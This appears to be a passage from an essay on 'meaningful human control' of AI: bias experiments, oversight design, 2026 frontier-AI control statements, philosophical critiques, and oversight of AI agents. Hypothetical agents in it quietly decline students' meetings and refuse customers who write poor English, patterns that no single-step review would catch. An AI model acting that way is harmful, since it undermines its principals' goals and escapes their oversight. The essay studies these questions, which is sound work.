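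In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They showed everyone who had an AI how much weight it gave each characteristic and how these weights produced each applicant's grade.

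The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. According to the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the generic AI introduced a bias against women and led to discrimination against Italian applicants. Advice from the fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Before choosing, 60% of the professionals had said they preferred German applicants, and professionals generally favoured applicants of their own nationality. Having an AI did not change how much these preferences affected their choices.

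This is strong evidence against the idea that a warned and informed professional will filter out a machine's discrimination, but weaker evidence of automation bias. Participants earned more if the people they chose performed well and nothing for being fair, so someone who followed the generic AI may have been carefully pursuing their own interests. Follow-up interviews with thirteen volunteers support this explanation, since participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An employee who reviews loan refusals has similar incentives. But the experiment did not reproduce that employee's workload, because no participant had to review 120 files.

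### The case for better-designed oversight

Gaudeul and colleagues argued that human oversight should be a designed system that does not depend on one person's vigilance. Reviewers should have guidance on when to override the AI, which participants in the experiment had asked for, and a way to record their reasons for overriding it. They should also see data on their own performance and biases, and the organisation should monitor the combined decisions of people and software for emerging discrimination. In the bank, somebody would compare the day's 120 refusals with those of previous months, which no reviewer can do one file at a time.

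The researchers did not test these measures, so the case for them still rests mostly on argument. Two results support it by suggesting that what reviewers can achieve depends heavily on the system around them. Removing gender and nationality from the AI's inputs reduced gender bias in the final choices, so a decision by designers helped where the reviewers' judgement had not. In George and colleagues' driving simulator, people caught the automation's failures faster under one steering arrangement than under another. Better oversight also costs money at first. McClune (2026) accepted this in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, but argued that the human in the loop needs "a real job" and that the expense would save a great deal later.

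Human review has purposes besides correcting errors. *Better together*, a paper on oversight under the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as further dimensions of fairness. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their explanation and answer for the refusal, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. A reviewer with four minutes and no contact with the applicant can hardly do either, however well they detect mistakes.

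### Human control in the statements of 2026

In September 2026, political leaders applied the language of control to the most advanced AI models. The office of Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. At its launch, the call had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

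The signatories wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They did not use Moyes's phrase or cite Article 36, so there is no evidence that they borrowed from him. They asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, independent evaluation, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution to set standards and verify compliance. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), described the aim as keeping the most advanced models under humanity's control. This differs from the control Moyes meant, because governments and inspectors could exercise it without any particular person understanding or judging any particular decision.

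The European Group on Ethics returned to AI on 16 November 2026, in a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors. The abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* calls for stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, and lists "human agency" among the things to protect. It does not mention meaningful human control, which the group had called essential in 2018. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit, reports that the advisers also called for "meaningful human oversight", which keeps "meaningful" but replaces "control" with "oversight", the AI Act's term.

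DG Humana asked whose agency the advisers meant, and imagined a clerk in a housing office who has 40 minutes to check a ranked list of 200 applicants, or 12 seconds for each name. The clerk can move any name but cannot see what the ranking left out, and the applicants cannot speak to the clerk. More time and a better screen would help the clerk, but the applicants would still have no say. The right to contest a decision under data protection law is meant to give them one.

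## Objections to stretching the phrase to all AI, 2022–2026

The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves several questions open, including whose agency an AI system should protect. In *The many meanings of meaningful human control* (2023), CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, announced a paper in which the philosopher Scott Robbins analysed the phrase word by word. He complained that people use it as though everyone knew what it meant.

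### Many demands under one phrase

In "meaningful human control", "meaningful" may describe the human. A child is the wrong person to supervise an automated car, and someone without medical training is the wrong person to check software that reads X-rays. More often the word describes the control, which a person may lack the time or information to exercise. Drivers need an average of 8 to 15 seconds to understand the road again after an automated car asks them to take over, which is too long in an emergency. The United States cancelled the visa waiver of Eyal Weizman, who investigates war crimes, after an algorithm flagged him as a threat. The official handling his case did not know why it had flagged him, and so had nothing to check. Robbins found a third sense, in which people should keep control over whatever is meaningful in life, including judgements of what is good or beautiful. In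 that sense, a machine may apply lending rules written by people, but should not derive its own unreadable rules from past loans.

The "human" in "meaningful human control" may be the designer, the operator, the government or the person the system affects. A cyclist, for example, gains some control over what happens next by catching a driver's eye, and loses it when software is driving. The word may also describe a style, as when chess commentators dismiss a strong move because no human would play it. Robbins read the tracking condition in this last sense, because a machine could respond to human moral reasons without anyone taking part in a particular decision.

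"Control" may apply to a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs, or the choice to use AI at all. Robbins cited a program for detecting skin cancer. Of the 2,436 training images with a recorded skin colour, only 10 showed darker skin. A doctor who is free to overrule every result controls the output completely, but one who doesn't know about the images has no reason to distrust the results for patients with darker skin. Two people can therefore agree that the program must be under meaningful human control but want humans to control different things. Robbins wanted those who use the phrase to specify which humans they mean and what those humans should control, but he did not propose dropping it.

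Article 36 (2016) replies that it left the phrase open deliberately. The legal scholar Crootof (2016) supports this defence in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, arguing that international law depends on states' consent and that states often find it easier to accept a vague principle first and settle its content later. States agreed, for example, that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment.

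The Geneva talks have partly confirmed this. Article 36 (2025) welcomed a draft text that would limit an autonomous weapon's types of target and the duration, area and scale of its operation. The draft isn't a treaty, and it requires "context-appropriate" rather than "meaningful" control, but it supplies some of the content the original phrase lacked.

Most other uses of the phrase have no such negotiation behind them. TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* applies it to a hiring algorithm that misjudges an applicant, and to Uber prices when people are fleeing a terrorist attack. People can easily agree that somebody should be able to step in without settling who, or how quickly. The philosophical theory is also deliberately open, though for a different reason. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that it leaves vague what it means to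 "understand" a system, so that designers can adapt the condition to their field. This benefits designers, because they help set the test that their own product has to pass.

Deliberate openness is therefore a good defence of the phrase only where some institution has the authority to settle its meaning. Courts and regulators can settle the meaning of a statute's words, as British ministers may for "meaningful human involvement", but nobody has that authority over a phrase in an ethics paper. Crootof suggested a safeguard that might help, an interpretive floor that would rule out any reading that weakened existing protections for civilians in war. Negligence and discrimination law set comparable floors for hospitals and employers, which would exclude some bad readings without establishing the right one.

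### What the control is for

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argued that people have to say why they want control before they can decide what form it should take. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, listed five purposes, each of which puts people in a different place:

- **Safety and precision.** A person belongs wherever tests show that they reduce errors. Sometimes that is nowhere.
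- **Responsibility and accountability.** Somebody has to answer for the result. Even an arbitrary assignment may do, provided that it is clear.
- **Morality and dignity.** If it violates human dignity for a machine to kill someone, a person has to make the final decision.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** The people affected need to understand the system well enough to challenge it, as a prisoner might challenge a risk score used in a parole decision.
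- **Institutional stability.** The public needs to see a person in charge. A backup driver may reassure pedestrians without making an automated car any safer.

The purposes also call for different explanations. For safety, users may only need to know when not to trust the system, but someone who will bear responsibility needs to know enough to form a justified belief about what it will do.

Davidovic's earlier essay, *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), shows how an arrangement can serve one purpose while defeating another. In its hypothetical example, software identifies targets better than people can, but during tests the operators wrongly distrust it whenever a target is next to something that resembles a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the operators start to agree with the software. This succeeds if the purpose is accuracy,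 but not if the purpose is to have someone who decides and can answer for the decision, because the developers have adjusted the screen until the operator accepts the software's judgement.

In the phrase's original setting, several of these purposes coincided. A commander who judged an attack could both prevent a mistake and answer for it, so Article 36 had less need to separate the purposes. Keeping them together also has an advantage, because an organisation free to choose its purpose may choose the easiest to meet. Davidovic's fifth purpose illustrates the danger. Article 36 introduced the phrase to exclude people who are there for show, so a backup driver who only reassures pedestrians does not exercise meaningful human control. Her main point still holds, though, because a hospital that wants both fewer errors and a doctor who answers for each diagnosis may need two separate arrangements,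 and the phrase doesn't make that clear.

### Rules and processes, or a hand on the trigger

Heather Roff, who wrote the 2016 paper on the four elements with Moyes, thinks much of the later debate rests on a misreading. She made the complaint in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, a week after representatives of more than 140 countries discussed autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024. According to Roff, meaningful human control is "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control over weapons systems". No army has ever had physical control over a stone from a sling, an arrow or a missile after releasing it, so every weapon in history would fail if the phrase required such control. People control weapons through training, doctrine and decisions about who may authorise what. Roff added that the misreading can do harm, since it means preferring an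 unguided bomb to a more accurate autonomous weapon merely because somebody pressed a button.

Part of this has independent support. In *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018), an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, Ekelhof found that discussions were typically limited to the weapon and its operator at the moment of use.

But meaningful human control always required more than rules and processes. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons*, which introduced the two papers of 2016, explained that control has to operate before, during and after the use of a weapon. It also required control over attacks at the lowest tactical level, and did not accept control at the operational or strategic level as a substitute. Roff is right that nobody has to hold the trigger, but somebody still has to judge each attack. Almost every company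 that uses AI has rules and processes, so if these were enough, the phrase applied to all AI would exclude as little as the British minister's promise of 2013.

Roff also reports that Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept", meant to get states to negotiate a ban. Her account is the only source for this remark, which would add little to the public record because Article 36's *Evaluating human control* openly called the phrase a "placeholder". A political origin doesn't make a concept empty, but it may have reduced support for the phrase. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, suggests that the Geneva negotiators changed their wording because some states had come to find "meaningful human control" too politicised.

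### Control set in advance

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further than Roff. He argues that a weapon that selects and attacks targets can be under meaningful human control even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch, and that armed forces may sometimes use such a weapon.

On Wood's account, people exercise control beforehand, by limiting what the weapon can do. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Its users can also choose where and when to use it, and specify what its sensors must detect before it fires. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible user would keep it away from building sites, and might send it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be using their machines.

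Wood also rejects the idea that a machine under control must respond to moral reasons. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, and a colleague who falls ill in the cold is coming to a meeting. He has a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot detect it. Wood says the thermostat is still under his control, and he is at fault if he forgets to adjust it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that Wood and the thermostat together failed to respond to a relevant reason. Both sides would blame Wood, but they differ over whether "control" means that a machine does what its user set it to do, or that the whole arrangement suits the situation.

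Wood judges a machine by whether it extends its user's will or leads the user to surrender that will. Software that recommends targets may leave people with less control than a weapon that fires by itself, even if a person approves every strike, because that person may defer to the software. In the European experiment on hiring and lending, professionals followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one even after being warned, which suggests that this worry also applies outside war.

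Wood accuses Article 36 and Human Rights Watch of turning the requirement into a "ban in disguise", because requiring people to take part in every attack would prohibit existing missile defences. The charge is only partly fair to Article 36. Its 2024 paper (Article 36, 2024) asked for a prohibition on systems that target people directly, along with further prohibitions and duties to ensure control, and the limits it welcomed a year later resemble Wood's own. But Article 36's *Remarks to session on 'Characteristics of LAWS'* (2015) had warned that meaningful human control over fully autonomous weapons would be very difficult to show. The remaining dispute is largely about how much one judgement can cover. Wood points out that an "attack" in law can be a large concerted effort, and Moyes feared that autonomy would stretch the term "attack" in this way.

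Davidovic had made a related argument in 2022. She argued that if a soldier may target one person who carries a rocket launcher, wears enemy uniform and is approaching a base, there is no moral difference in telling a machine to target anyone who fits that description, provided the information is equally good. The difficulty is in that condition, because a soldier looking at one person has information from that moment, whereas a description written in advance cannot reflect later changes.

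Wood expects his argument to apply in other fields "subject to modifications". He assumes that users act in good faith, that they know the system's limits, and that it does not learn while in use. An industrial robot in a fenced area could meet these conditions. He also cites the view that because war is so dangerous, methods of control acceptable there should be at least as acceptable in fields that are no riskier. This is less convincing, because the law of war tolerates some foreseeable harm to bystanders that a hospital could not impose on its patients. Careful limits set in advance may let a bank extend its own will through its lending software, but they do not satisfy any legal right a refused applicant may have to be heard by a person.

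### Four hundred steps, twenty tasks or one deployment

Outside war, it is harder to decide how much one human judgement may cover, because there is no "attack" to serve as the unit. Even in the weapons debate, the unit had begun to become less specific. Human Rights Watch proposed a treaty that would require meaningful human control over "the use of force", a broad term chosen partly to cover technologies that nobody can foresee.

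Suppose a company deploys an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to resolve 20 customer complaints. The agent takes 400 steps, such as looking up an order, checking the refund policy and sending a reply. If each judgement takes two minutes, a person who controls every step makes 400 judgements in 13 hours and 20 minutes. A person who controls each complaint makes 20 judgements in 40 minutes, and one who controls the whole deployment makes one judgement in two minutes. In all three cases the company could say that a person judges each unit, whether the unit is a step, a complaint or the deployment.

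The smallest unit is not always the best. Someone who checks every step might catch a reply to the wrong customer, and someone who reads a whole complaint might notice an unfair refusal. Only someone who compares all 20 complaints would see that the agent mostly refuses customers who write poor English.

Defenders of the wider use can reply that the size of an attack isn't fixed either. But the law of war at least imposes duties on particular people for each attack, and a commander who stretches the term has to defend that reading. The company may choose what each human judgement covers, and a single judgement for the whole deployment takes by far the least time. Data protection law sometimes requires a judgement for each decision about a person, which would mean 20 judgements here if a refusal affected the customer seriously enough. The company could also require a judgement before any step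 that is hard to undo. If 30 of the 400 steps send money or messages outside the company, the person needs an hour. That seems a sensible compromise, but the company would be adopting it voluntarily, whereas the law on attacks binds a commander.

### An extension to AI agents

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Kevin Baum and three colleagues tried to solve this problem by moving most human control to before and after the agent acts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the leader of a research group. It has a sound reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of those meetings turn out to be with students who wanted supervision, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The leader considers mentoring an important part of her job and would object to this pattern, but no single refusal would reveal it.

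The leader therefore writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the values and commitments it should weigh, and when it must stop and consult her. She then lets the agent work, inspects the record of what it did, and revises the agenda. In the example of the 400 steps, a person would approve the agenda in advance, answer any questions the agent referred back, and review the 20 tasks as a group. The review could reveal the bias against customers who write poor English, but only after some of them had been refused.

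Baum and colleagues had to change tracking in three ways to fit agents. It now concentrates on distant reasons, such as the leader's commitment to her students, it applies to a whole course of action, and the reasons belong to somebody's role. The third change is their answer to Veluwenkamp's worry that moral reasons shared by everyone cannot show who is responsible. The duty to supervise these students, for example, is the leader's own.

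The largest change is to the tracing condition. Baum and colleagues hold the leader answerable for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen it, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. She must explain what happened, and may be able to justify or excuse it. If the technology failed to follow a reasonable agenda, its provider is answerable too. This closes the responsibility gap by making somebody answerable in advance. The 2018 tracing condition required a person in a position to understand the system and its possible effects, which is harder to arrange.

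The result is still recognisably the 2018 theory, but it is further from Moyes's account. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that writing agendas and keeping records can become something done only for show, and that the work takes much of the leader's time. Their account of responsibility applies to one person in charge, but not to several people or to groups of agents that negotiate with each other. They also say that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if developers cannot yet build ones that follow an agenda people can inspect and revise.

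Kozlovski raises the problem that reasons do not always favour a single course of action, which no agenda can entirely remove. If a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report, the leader's reasons may support either choice. Her reasons do not explain why an agent picked one over the other, even if it took them into account, and she may be unable to explain the choice either. An agent that makes hundreds of choices will probably meet many such cases.

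### An extension to machine learning in science

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026), a philosopher at the University of Bristol, applied the two conditions to scientific research, where there is no victim and often no decision about a person. Ratti was responding to Paul Humphreys, who had argued that machine learning pushes scientists away from the centre of their work because it represents the world in ways they may be unable to interpret.

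In his version of tracking, a "scientific item" must respond to the standards of the relevant scientists. Tracing requires that at least one scientist can follow how the item works in the terms of their discipline. Biologists who copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, for example, can check each step against accepted benchmarks and explain how they obtained the result. A neural network that identifies cancer from irrelevant marks on medical images fails the tracking condition, much as the husky classifier did.

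Ratti argues that Humphreys was too pessimistic, since how much control scientists lose depends on their goal. In cancer genomics, a large model may be useless for explaining how a tumour develops, because biologists cannot match the model's parts to genes and processes. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's results with clinical and laboratory measurements, and the tracking condition holds. People also choose the data and decide which errors matter most, such as whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm.

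Ratti's adaptation changes the theory more than the one for agents does. Scientific standards replace moral reasons, tracing no longer requires anyone to recognise their moral responsibility, and control becomes explicitly a matter of degree. The thing under control may be an instrument, a method or an entire project, and Ratti admits in a footnote that "scientific item" is vague, so this version also fails to specify the unit of control. It keeps the structure of the 2018 theory but has a purpose absent from Davidovic's list, reliable knowledge. It is better to treat this as a related concept than as the same one, and Ratti's own name for it, "epistemic control", makes that easy.

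His paper also identifies a difficulty that bears on the original theory. Machine learning predicts well but explains poorly, so biologists who adopt it may start to value prediction more. The model then meets their standards partly because they have changed them to suit it. Similarly, an employer could redefine a good applicant as one its hiring software can score, and the software would then pass a test of tracking that the employer had adapted to it.
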